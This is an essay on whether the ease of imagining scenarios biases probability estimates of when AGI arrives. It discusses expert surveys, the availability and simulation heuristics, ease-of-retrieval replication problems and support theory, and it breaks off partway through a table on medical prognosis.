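# How ease of imagining scenarios affects probability estimates for when AGI arrives

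## AGI date forecasts and the argument about imagination

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Since at least 2009, researchers have asked experts when it will arrive. A few published dates come from explicit models, but most are judgments, and people may judge when something unprecedented will happen partly by trying to picture how. An event's imaginability is how easily a person can construct a concrete scenario in which it happens. If imaginability affects the probabilities people give, then dates whose paths are hard to picture could get less probability than the evidence warrants, and AGI forecasts would be biased. It is less obvious whether they would be too early or too late.

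### What a forecast of arrival contains

"When will AGI arrive?" invites a single year, and a single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A fuller answer is a forecast distribution: the forecaster's probabilities that AGI will have arrived by each year, including the chance that it never arrives. An invented forecaster might divide the future like this:

| Arrival of AGI | Probability | Total so far |
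|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 50% |
| 2041 to 2075 | 20% | 70% |
| After 2075 | 15% | 85% |
| Never | 15% | 100% |

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%, here the end of 2040. The last two rows together give 30% to arrival after about 2075 or never. A second forecaster could also give 50% by 2040, but put 48% on the years from 2041 to 2075 and only 2% on later dates or never. The two forecasts would have the same median, even though their probabilities for that last category differ by a factor of fifteen.

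The five rows do not overlap and together cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. This follows from additivity: if A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). Splitting a row into smaller parts should therefore not change its total probability. Someone who gives 15% to "after 2075" should still give a total of 15% when considering 2076 to 2100 and "after 2100" separately. Any decrease in one row's probability must also be matched by an increase elsewhere, so if late dates are underrated, something else must be overrated.

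Some surveys report a median only for the case in which AGI does arrive, which gives an earlier date. The invented forecaster puts the chance that AGI ever arrives at 85%. Half of that is 42.5%, which the running total reaches in the middle of 2038 if the probability is spread evenly within each period. Leaving out the "never" row moves the headline date two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster's opinion has not changed.

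### The survey of AI researchers and the current dates

Much of the evidence on how AI experts answer such questions comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. They kept the topic vague in the invitation so that it would not especially attract people with strong views. Even so, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, people who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have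 given somewhat earlier dates. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that the respondents, though experts in AI research, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

ESPAI is useful here because it randomly assigns people to different versions of its questions. The groups are therefore alike on average, so when their answers differ by more than chance would allow, the difference must come from the questions. In one such split, half the respondents got fixed-years questions, which name a year and ask for the probability of arrival by then. The other half got fixed-probabilities questions, which name a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and ask for the year by which it is reached. The fixed-probabilities questions tend to produce earlier dates.

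Respondents also differed in which event they forecast. Some forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), when every occupation could be automated to the same standard. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and both exclude work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A respondent who followed it would have left out wars and other catastrophes that might delay research, however easily they came to mind.

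Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's three points and then averaged the curves, so that the group's probability of arrival by year t is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

where F₁ to Fₙ are the individual curves. The published "50% year" is the year in which this average reaches one half. As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out, both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

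Those choices matter most for late dates. The fixed-years questions asked about 10, 20 and usually 50 years ahead (40 for HLMI, a mistake carried over from earlier rounds), so in 2023 none of them reached 2075. For the half of the sample that got these questions, probabilities for later dates are extrapolated from answers about nearer ones. The other half could name a year as distant as they liked, but the survey didn't ask them how probable a late date was. A gamma curve also rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent an answer of "never". In 2023 the team entered such answers as 100,000,000 years; in 2022 they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave.

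The chance that something has happened by a given year cannot fall as the year gets later, but it did in 555 answers from 206 people, so the team discarded them. They dropped another 117 answers because the three probabilities summed to 100 and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents presumably gave shares of a whole instead of the intended cumulative probabilities.

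Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They did not give full automation of labor (FAOL) a 50% chance until 2116. These appear to be the newest published figures, since AI Impacts still described its 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

Other forecasts in late 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because they define the target differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of predicting events. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if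 so, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by 80,000 Hours, reports that the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2026 was a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. It also found that every group it covered had moved its dates earlier in recent years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They put most weight on an estimate that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it used to be. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that this is evidence about automating AI research, and that progress in other fields may have to wait for data that are slow to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,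 There's No Time*, collects the views of many sceptics and other revised forecasts from the same weeks, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

The LEAP figures have the same structure as the invented forecast above. The median expert leaves 20% for "after 2100 or never", and the median date of 2050 applies only to the other 80%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or about 40%. The panel's 75% date, which also assumes that AGI arrives, is 2065, so the chance by then is about 60%. The overall median would fall somewhere between those years. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers, but they show how easily a headline can leave out the 20%.

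### The argument and its rival

The case that imaginability distorts these forecasts has four premises:

1. People judge how likely a future event is partly by how easily they can construct a path to it.
2. That ease varies for reasons unrelated to the event's likelihood.
3. Paths to late dates, and paths by unusual routes, are harder to construct than paths to nearer dates along the present course.
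4. The methods that surveys use do not correct for this.

Therefore, late dates and unusual routes get too little probability.

An unusual route is one in which AGI comes from something other than further development of present methods, or is delayed by an event such as a war, a ban or a slump. A researcher who works on language models every day can easily imagine such models improving until they amount to AGI. To imagine AGI arriving in 2090 from a method nobody has yet thought of, she would have to invent the method or leave it unspecified. She would also have to explain what went wrong with present methods and what people did for sixty years. According to the argument, she notices how hard this scenario is to imagine and takes that as a sign that it is improbable.

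The argument fails without its second premise. If futures were improbable to the same degree that people found them hard to picture, ease of imagining would be a sound guide to probability and nothing would need correcting. The third premise has to hold for AGI dates in particular, because the psychology could be right in general and still have no effect on these forecasts, or shift them in the opposite direction. The fourth premise is a claim about procedures. ESPAI's random assignment can show that two wordings lead to different dates, but finding a difference does not remove it, and combining the answers to both wordings gives a correct result only if their errors cancel.

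The first premise also doesn't apply to every forecast, because some forecasters hardly rely on scenarios. Grace and colleagues separate judgment-based forecasts from model-based ones, which calculate a date from stated assumptions. The models they list, all from a review published in January 2023, have medians of 2052, 2064, some time after 2100 and some time after 3000, while the judgment-based forecasts mostly fall between 2031 and 2060. The later model dates seem to support the argument, since models depend less on a story, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of imagination because people also choose a model's assumptions. Models can also give early dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used models, most of them simple extrapolations of recent trends, that put an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027 or 2028, though this target is narrower than AGI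 and their data are almost four years newer.

The rival argument shares the first two premises but contradicts the third. On this view, AGI is hard to imagine because a world in which machines do all the work better than people is unlike anything anyone has lived through. A world without AGI takes no effort to imagine because it is the present one, continued. Someone estimating the probability of AGI by 2030 has to imagine the whole transformation happening within four years, starting from offices and laboratories they know well, and will probably fail to make the story convincing. If the argument is right, people give too little probability to early dates and too much to later dates or to never, so published medians are too late.

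Suppose the invented forecast's numbers are exactly what the evidence supports, with probability again spread evenly within each period. If difficulty imagining late arrival halves the 30% for late dates, and the three earlier periods absorb the missing 15 points in proportion to their size, the median moves by less than three years, from the end of 2040 to early 2038. If the rival is right and the 20% for arrival by 2030 is halved instead, the other periods absorb the missing ten points and the median moves to about 2050. This shift is larger because the forecast spreads its probability thinly after 2040, so the cumulative probability takes years to make up a small loss.

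Both effects can operate in the same person at once. Halving both the late share and the early share, and moving the lost probability to the years from 2031 to 2075, puts the median in November 2039, barely a year from where it began. A plausible-looking median is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is free of either distortion.

AGI forecasts cannot yet be tested against what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to tell how well calibrated they are. Evidence that ease of imagining affects their forecasts therefore has to come from experiments on other events, where psychologists can change how easily an event comes to mind without changing its likelihood, and from surveys that ask the same AGI question in more than one way.

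## Judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind

Psychologists have studied the argument's first premise for half a century. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often estimate a frequency or probability by how easily instances come to mind. They called this rule of thumb the availability heuristic. Someone guessing a town's divorce rate, for example, thinks of acquaintances who have divorced.

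In one test, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people favoured first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that they appear there twice as often. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place. Another test required hardly any memory. People looked at two grids of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two, and estimated how many paths lead from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Of 54 people, 46 thought the wide grid had more paths. The median estimates were 40 for the wide grid and 18 for the narrow one, although both have 512. Paths through the wide grid are shorter and easier to trace, which apparently led people to think there were more of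 them.

Anyone can check the answers to those questions by counting. At the end of the paper, Tversky and Kahneman turned to events so unusual that past cases seem irrelevant. They suggested that people try to construct scenarios leading from the present to such an event, and use the difficulty of doing so as a clue to its likelihood. If people can't think of a reasonable scenario, they treat the event as impossible or very unlikely. This is almost exactly the first premise of the argument about AGI dates, but it was a conjecture that none of the paper's ten studies tested.

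In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of judgment the simulation heuristic. People judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can run a mental model of the situation that produces it. Availability covers recalling and constructing, while simulation covers only constructing, which is all anyone can do for AGI. Keren and Teigen, in a chapter of the *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making*, suggest that Kahneman and Tversky's research programme may have succeeded partly because of this heuristic, since readers could easily imagine the problems it used.

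### Amount, ease and vividness

Suppose a researcher tries to think of ways AGI could fail to arrive before 2075. She comes up with six, the last two with difficulty, and she pictures one of them, a war over Taiwan, in sharp detail. The amount of content is the number of scenarios, six. The ease is how the search felt, which was comfortable at first and then hard. The vividness is how sharply she pictures the war.

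People use "availability" for all three, although they can have opposite effects on an estimate. The researcher will find six scenarios more persuasive than two if she goes by amount, but if she goes by ease, her struggle to think of them may lead her to conclude that there can't be many ways for AGI to be late. One participant in *availability heuristic considered ambiguous*, a LessWrong forum discussion, explains that people sometimes use the feeling of ease and sometimes the content that comes to mind. Vividness can matter when there is only one instance, as in Tversky and Kahneman's example of a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely.

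A survey designer who suspects that respondents neglect late dates for AGI might ask them to list ten ways in which it could be late. If respondents judge likelihood by what they list, the exercise should raise the probability they give to late dates, but if they judge by how easily the examples come to mind, it could lower that probability, because ten may be hard to think of.

### Imagining an outcome

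*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win–loss record. This suggests that imagining the season did not change what they believed about the team, which should have affected both predictions.

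Some of Carroll's participants also had to explain the outcome they imagined. They answered no differently from those who only imagined it, so explaining seems to have added nothing to the effect of imagining. Other psychologists have found that explaining an outcome is enough to make people judge it more likely. Hirt and Markman call this effect robust and cite work in which people remained more confident a week later in theories they had been asked to explain.

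In Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. In a further experiment, homeowners either imagined enjoying cable television or received information about its benefits. *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (Thomas, Hannula and Loftus, 2007) reports that those who imagined it were more likely to ask for a free trial week and eventually to subscribe. This shows that imagining something can affect real decisions, but picturing cable may have made the homeowners want it more without changing how probable they thought anything was.

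In these experiments the researchers chose what people imagined, and each person usually imagined it once. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) let people construct their own scenes and varied how many times they imagined each one. Thirty Boston University students listed people, places and small objects they knew, and the experimenters combined these at random into 90 sets. For each set, the students had 12.5 seconds to imagine an encounter within the next five years, which had to be positive, negative or neutral. The next day they imagined half of the scenes three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 and rated each on several five-point scales. The table gives the average ratings for scenes they had imagined once or four times that day.

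| Kind of scene | Plausibility, once | Plausibility, four times | Ease, once | Ease, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 3.04 | 4.02 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 3.04 | 3.98 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 3.77 |

Repetition raised the plausibility of the emotional scenes by a third to a half of a point. The increases were 0.72 and 0.89 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The small rise for neutral scenes could have been due to chance. Since the experimenters had drawn the combinations at random and chosen which ones to repeat, a fourth rehearsal gave the students no information about what would happen. After one rehearsal, the students rated negative scenes as less plausible than neutral ones, but after four the difference had disappeared. The initial difference fits their general expectations, since fifteen of them estimated that only 18% of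 their daily experiences over the next five years would be negative, against 44% neutral.

But ease cannot be the whole explanation, because neutral scenes also became much easier to imagine, by almost three-quarters of a point, and hardly gained in plausibility. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most for emotional scenes also tended to report larger increases in ease (a correlation of 0.42), detail (0.38) and especially emotional arousal (0.59). These correlations come from only 30 people, and Szpunar and Schacter warn against reading them as causes. They also asked about plausibility instead of likelihood, because students might have rated nearly all such specific scenes as very unlikely. Their results can't be converted into percentage points on a forecast. If arousal matters as much as they suggest, the AGI scenarios most likely to seem more plausible after rehearsal are the frightening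 and wonderful ones, while a long period of modest progress would gain little.

Personal involvement seems to matter too. Thomas and colleagues asked students how many caffeinated soft drinks they had in a week, and later had some of them imagine choosing something else. Students who imagined a scenario that applied to themselves lowered their average estimate from 11.1 to 5.4, while those who imagined one that did not apply to them lowered theirs only from 11.0 to 10.0. Some may really have drunk less, so the study doesn't isolate the effect on belief. More surprisingly, the first group misremembered their original answers, recalling an average of 4.9 instead of 11.1. A forecaster whose AGI dates have shifted after much imagining might be equally unaware of the change.

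### An invented disease

All these outcomes were fairly easy to picture, but the argument about late dates needs evidence about events that people try to imagine but struggle to. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985).

The researchers told students about an illness called hyposcenia-B, which they had made up so nobody could know how common it was or remember anyone who had caught it. One description listed symptoms that most people have had: low energy, muscle aches and severe headaches. The other listed a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver, which are much harder to imagine having. Some students only read a description, while others also tried to imagine having the illness. All the students then judged how likely they were to contract it.

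Students who had imagined the illness with easy symptoms thought it more likely than those who had only read about it, but trying to imagine the illness with hard symptoms made it seem less likely. This reversal is the most important result in this line of research for AGI forecasts. Carroll's and Gregory's findings could mean only that people think any event more likely once they pay attention to it. If so, the hard symptoms should also have raised the estimate, though perhaps by less. Instead the students seem to have taken their difficulty as a sign that the illness was unlikely, as a researcher does, according to the argument, when she can't picture AGI arriving in 2090.

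Students may also have judged the two illnesses differently because an inflamed liver sounds rarer and more serious than a headache. The groups that only read the descriptions saw the same symptoms, so the symptoms alone cannot explain why imagining raised one estimate and lowered the other. But students who spent longer thinking about an inflamed liver may have had more time to notice how unusual it is.

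Later experiments give the finding some support. One used the same invented disease with undergraduates and again found that imagining the symptoms changed how vulnerable they felt. *Ease of Imagination, Message Framing and Physical Activity Messages* used symptoms of real diseases and took their seriousness into account. Before the main experiment, 128 people rated 25 symptoms for how easy they were to imagine and how serious they seemed, and the researchers chose easy and hard ones that people generally regarded as serious. Ease of imagining still had an effect among the 175 participants in the main experiment. Those who rarely exercised and had tried to imagine hard symptoms had the worst attitudes towards exercise. However, the researchers measured attitudes and did not ask for probabilities. They also failed to replicate the earlier result they were testing, which concerned how ease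 combines with the wording of health messages.

Forecasting AGI differs from the hyposcenia-B experiment in several ways. The students judged a personal risk immediately after an exercise set by an experimenter. AI researchers have often thought about AGI for years, and many have arguments for their dates that don't depend on a scenario. A typical survey also doesn't ask anyone to imagine a late arrival. Respondents who never try to imagine one won't feel any difficulty, but they may still give late dates too little probability because they overlook them. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, who model probability judgments as the result of selective memory, cite evidence that people overestimate unlikely events when something brings them to mind and neglect them when nothing does. Support theory, an older account of how an event's description affects its judged probability, also deals with the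 neglect of possibilities that nobody mentions.

### Recalling three examples or eight

Sherman's students may have reacted to a feeling of difficulty, or they may have just imagined less. To tell these apart, psychologists needed a task in which people produce more content but find it harder. *When Thinking Feels Difficult* (Schwarz, 2005) describes one. Male undergraduates recalled either three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease, and then rated that risk on a seven-point scale. Among men with no family history of the disease, the average rating was 3.9 after recalling three risky habits and 3.1 after recalling eight. Eight risky habits are more evidence of danger than three, but they are harder to recall, and the men seem to have concluded from the difficulty that they could not be taking many risks. Recalling protective habits had the opposite effect, with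 the men rating their risk higher after listing eight (4.3) than after listing three (3.1).

Men who did have a family history felt more at risk the more risky habits they recalled. Schwarz's explanation is that people rely on how easily examples come to mind when a question matters little to them or they are in a hurry, and on the content of the examples when they have reason to think carefully. The effect of ease also disappears when people can blame the difficulty of recall on something else, such as background music.

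Hundreds of studies have used this design, usually under the name "ease of retrieval". *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 582 results from 142 papers and found a medium-sized effect. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of it. The rest may come from counterexamples that occur to people during a long search. Weingarten and Hutchinson also found signs of publication bias, in which studies that find an effect are more likely to be submitted and published, and estimated that correcting for it could reduce the effect by up to a third.

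Correcting for publication bias may reduce the effect to nothing. In Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack showed that seven results, each from fewer than ten participants, had strongly influenced an earlier estimate. When he gave larger studies more weight, the corrected effect fell to 0.006 on a scale similar to a correlation. He then collected 128 published tests and got −0.016, with a margin of error that excludes all but a tiny effect. Of those tests, 83% were statistically significant, but their results clustered just above the threshold for significance. He estimated from this pattern that the figure would have been 8% if researchers had published every test they ran. His correction treats the larger effects in small studies as a product of bias, although small studies can also differ in other ways, such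 as by using stronger manipulations.

Large replications, which don't depend on such corrections, support Schimmack's conclusion. In the best-known study in this literature, published in 1991, people who recalled twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated twelve experiments in a nationally representative sample, and only the assertiveness study, with 1,323 participants, failed to replicate. Groncki and colleagues, in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021), also failed to replicate it with 661 people, after three studies in which ease had no effect on eyewitnesses' confidence. In three of their four studies, people found the longer task harder but did not use that difficulty in their judgments. In two preregistered experiments with 392 people,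 *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, by Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, similarly found that varying how much people had to recall changed how easy recall felt but had no detectable effect on what they later liked.

The strongest surviving evidence comes from judgments about which people had no settled opinion. In three experiments that Schimmack singles out, people who recalled a few low-priced products rated a shop as cheaper than did people who recalled many. He suggests that they knew little about the shop, whereas adults have known for years how assertive they are. Estimates of when AGI will arrive could resemble either case. A researcher who has often told colleagues "around 2045" will probably repeat that date however easily scenarios come to mind, while one who has never considered the question has to rely on impressions formed in the moment.

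Five of the strongest results that Schimmack found came from a group led by the psychologist Lawrence Sanna, who has since retracted eight articles. Schwarz's review relies on joint work with Sanna for one of its findings. People who had learned how a historical war ended and then listed ten ways it could have ended differently rated the actual outcome as more inevitable (0.68) than people who listed none (0.58). If this finding were reliable, asking forecasters for many alternative futures could strengthen their belief in the one they already expect. Until independent researchers replicate it, it is only a reason to test such exercises before using them.

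The experiments on imagining outcomes could be right even if those on felt ease are wrong. Sherman's students could have lowered their estimates because they failed to imagine a convincing case of the illness, however hard the attempt felt. Forecasters would likewise give a late AGI date less probability if they could find no path to it. But most of this work is also old, and Szpunar and Schacter's experiment had only 30 participants. Nobody seems to have examined these experiments for publication bias as thoroughly as Schimmack examined the recall studies. The first premise is therefore plausible for events that people have actively tried to imagine, especially emotional ones, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The stronger claim that the feeling of difficulty drives the judgment has poor support.

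### When ease is a good guide

If people judge likelihood by ease, they may be right to. Tversky and Kahneman considered ease a generally valid clue, because people recall common things better than rare ones and imagine likely events more easily than unlikely ones. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they compared such rules of thumb to judging distance by how sharp an object looks. That rule usually works because nearby objects look sharper, but people overestimate distances in poor visibility because everything is blurred.

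Bayes' rule shows how much ease should count. Let A mean that an event happens and E that a path to it comes easily to mind. Then

odds of A given E = prior odds of A × P(E | A) / P(E | not A)

The last fraction compares how often a path is easy to imagine for events that happen with how often one is easy to imagine for events that don't. If the two rates are equal, the ease of imagining a path is no evidence of whether the event will happen.

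Judging by ease can be sensible for events a year or two away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster can easily picture 60% of the events that later happen and 30% of those that don't. If an event is easy to picture, the fraction is 60/30, and a probability that would otherwise be 20% should rise to 33%. If it is hard to picture, the fraction is 40/70, and the probability should fall to 12.5%.

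Nearly everything sixty years ahead is hard to picture, including what will actually happen. Suppose a forecaster can easily picture 5% of the distant events that come true and 3% of those that don't. Difficulty picturing an event should then multiply its odds by 95/97, which lowers a probability of 20% to 19.7%. A forecaster who applied the discount that works for next year's events would lower it to 12.5%, a cut of more than a third for no good reason.

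The same reasoning applies to early dates. If people would find it hard to picture AGI arriving within four years whether or not it was about to arrive, their difficulty is weak evidence against it. So the second premise, that ease of imagining varies for reasons unrelated to likelihood, can hold for both early and late dates.

People have no memories of an event that has never occurred, so how easily they can imagine it must depend on something else. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2023) propose that people simulate such an event from experiences that resemble it, including ones from unrelated areas of life. They found support in a survey about Covid, which was a new risk at the time, and in an experiment that prompted people's memories before asking about the risk of a cyberattack. Two forecasters with the same information about AI could therefore make different estimates because only one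 of them has lived through a sudden upheaval.

Such experience can be informative. In the pilot ratings for the exercise study, people over 55 found an irregular heartbeat easy to imagine and students did not. An irregular heartbeat is more common in later life, so the older group's ease was a fair guide to their own risk, but a poor guide to the students' risk. Experience can also mislead, as in an example from Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper. The geographer Robert Kates had found that people on flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to prepare for. They could not picture a flood unlike any they had seen, but this was not evidence that such a flood was unlikely.

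Tversky and Kahneman list other influences on how easily a scenario comes to mind that have little to do with its likelihood. A film about an accidental nuclear war can make one seem more probable. People dwell on outcomes they badly want or fear, which makes those outcomes easier to imagine. They also tend to construct simple scenarios, in which most things stay as they are, only the obvious things change, and changes seldom interact. Once someone has a compelling scenario in mind, others become harder to think of. For AGI, a simple scenario could be that present methods keep improving until they are good enough, or that ordinary life goes on much as before. The tendency toward simplicity doesn't determine which of these a forecaster will find easier to imagine.

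Difficulty imagining a scenario deserves more weight when the forecaster can say what causes the difficulty. An engineer who can't picture a data centre ten times larger by next year, because no power station could supply it, has found an actual obstacle. She could probably have pictured it if it were feasible. A researcher who can't picture the unknown method that leads to AGI in 2090 hasn't found an obstacle, because anyone who could picture that method in working detail would already have invented it. The researcher would fail to picture it however likely it was to be discovered.

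## How naming the ways an event could happen raises its estimated probability

When a survey draws attention to a neglected possibility by naming it, such as a war that delays AGI, people usually give the outcome a higher probability, even if they already knew about the possibility. Psychologists call replacing a general description of an event with a list of specific ways it could happen "unpacking". Amos Tversky, who had proposed the availability heuristic with Kahneman, and the psychologist Derek Koehler built a theory around the effect in *Support Theory* (1994).

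### Probabilities of descriptions

In standard probability theory an event has one probability, however anyone describes it. Support theory is an account of what people actually do, and in it they attach probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has a certain support, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If exactly one of the descriptions A and B is true, then

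P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each.

Suppose a forecaster assigns support of 6 to "AGI by 2060" and 4 to "no AGI by 2060", so she gives the second outcome a probability of 4/10, or 40%. A survey writer then replaces that outcome with four possible main causes of delay, which we assume cover every case: a war, a ban, a slump in investment, and a technical obstacle that present methods can't overcome. If she considers each cause separately and assigns it support of 2, their total support is 8, and her probability of no AGI by 2060 rises to 8/14, or 57%. Without learning anything new about the causes, she has gone from thinking AGI will probably arrive by 2060 to thinking it probably won't.

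Tversky and Koehler originally assumed that a list of possibilities has exactly as much support as its members have separately. In 1997 Tversky and Yuval Rottenstreich relaxed this assumption, because people often give a list less than its members would get one at a time. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write the revised rule as

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

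where A₁ and A₂ are the two ways in which A could happen. In their example, A is "Joe will fly to Miami this year", and the list is "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure". The list has at least as much support as the general description, which is implicit subadditivity. Business and pleasure have at least as much support when people judge them separately as when they judge the list as a whole, which is explicit subadditivity. Subadditivity in general means judging a whole event less probable than the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

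If the AGI forecaster reads the four causes of delay as a single option, "no AGI by 2060 because of a war, a ban, a slump or a technical obstacle", that option might have a support of 6, halfway between the support for the general description and that for the four separate judgments. It would then get 6/12, or 50%. A survey that only mentions causes of delay should therefore have a smaller effect than one that asks for the probability of each.

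The formula also works in the other direction. Suppose the survey writer leaves "no AGI by 2060" unchanged and names three routes by which AGI could arrive sooner, each with support 3.

| How the survey describes AGI by 2060 | How it describes no AGI by 2060 | Support for each | Probability of no AGI by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general terms | In general terms | 6 and 4 | 40% |
| In general terms | Four causes, judged separately | 6 and 8 | 57% |
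| Three routes, judged separately | In general terms | 9 and 4 | 31% |
| Three routes, judged separately | Four causes, judged separately | 9 and 8 | 47% |

Ease of imagining can be one of the sources of support in this theory. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) write in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* that support may reflect hard data, such as a homicide rate, or an impression formed using a rule of thumb such as availability. Unpacking could raise support by reminding people of something they had overlooked or drawing their attention to something they already had in mind. Either way, people don't have to search for examples, so the effect of unpacking largely doesn't depend on the disputed experiments on how easy recall feels.

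### Causes missing from a list

The best-known demonstration predates the theory. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* tested how well people notice what is missing from a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to divide a failure into its possible causes. College students imagined 100 delays caused by a car failing to start and divided them among the causes shown. Some saw the full tree, which had six named branches, including the battery and the ignition system, and a residual category, "all other problems", for every cause not named. Others saw a tree with only three named branches and the residual category. The researchers warned both groups that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

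One of the shortened trees left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full tree had attributed 39% of failures to those three branches and 7.8% to "all other problems", so "all other problems" should have received 46.8% in the shortened tree. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that its share only doubled. Most of the missing share went to the three causes still listed. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

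If AI researchers behave like the mechanics, they will underestimate the probability of "some other way" when a survey lists it alongside three specific routes to AGI, however much they know about AI. Unusual routes will probably fall under "some other way", since a survey writer can't name a method that nobody has invented.

In the fault-tree experiments, Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, while splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. This fits the 1997 revision, in which possibilities gain the most support when people judge each one separately. But people may also have started by giving each branch an equal share of the probability and then adjusted too little. That would be an example of partition dependence, in which probabilities shift with how the possibilities are divided into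 options.

People might also put too little in the residual category because they fail to think of the missing causes or are unsure where a cause belongs. For example, a battery that a vandal has drained could count as a battery problem or as mischief. They may also trust whoever drew the tree not to have left out anything important, a reasonable inference rather than a lapse of memory. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tried to separate these explanations by varying the cover story's credibility and by observing separately which causes people came up with and how they categorised them. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity can make the problem worse.

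Doctors make the same kind of error with diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. Both groups knew that the patient had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. Doctors with the short list put an average of 50% on "none of the above", while those with the long list put an average of 69% on the same possibilities, now divided between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

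Leaving appendicitis off the list made a surprisingly large difference, given that any doctor knows pain in that place can mean appendicitis. Similarly, AI researchers may not give full weight to the possibility that governments restrict AI or investors lose patience when a survey leaves these unnamed, even though they know both could happen.

### One possibility against the rest

Most forecasts of AGI don't involve a list of causes, and people give a probability for one outcome at a time. A second experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues is closer to this situation, and it also concerns the time until an event. They described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

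| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
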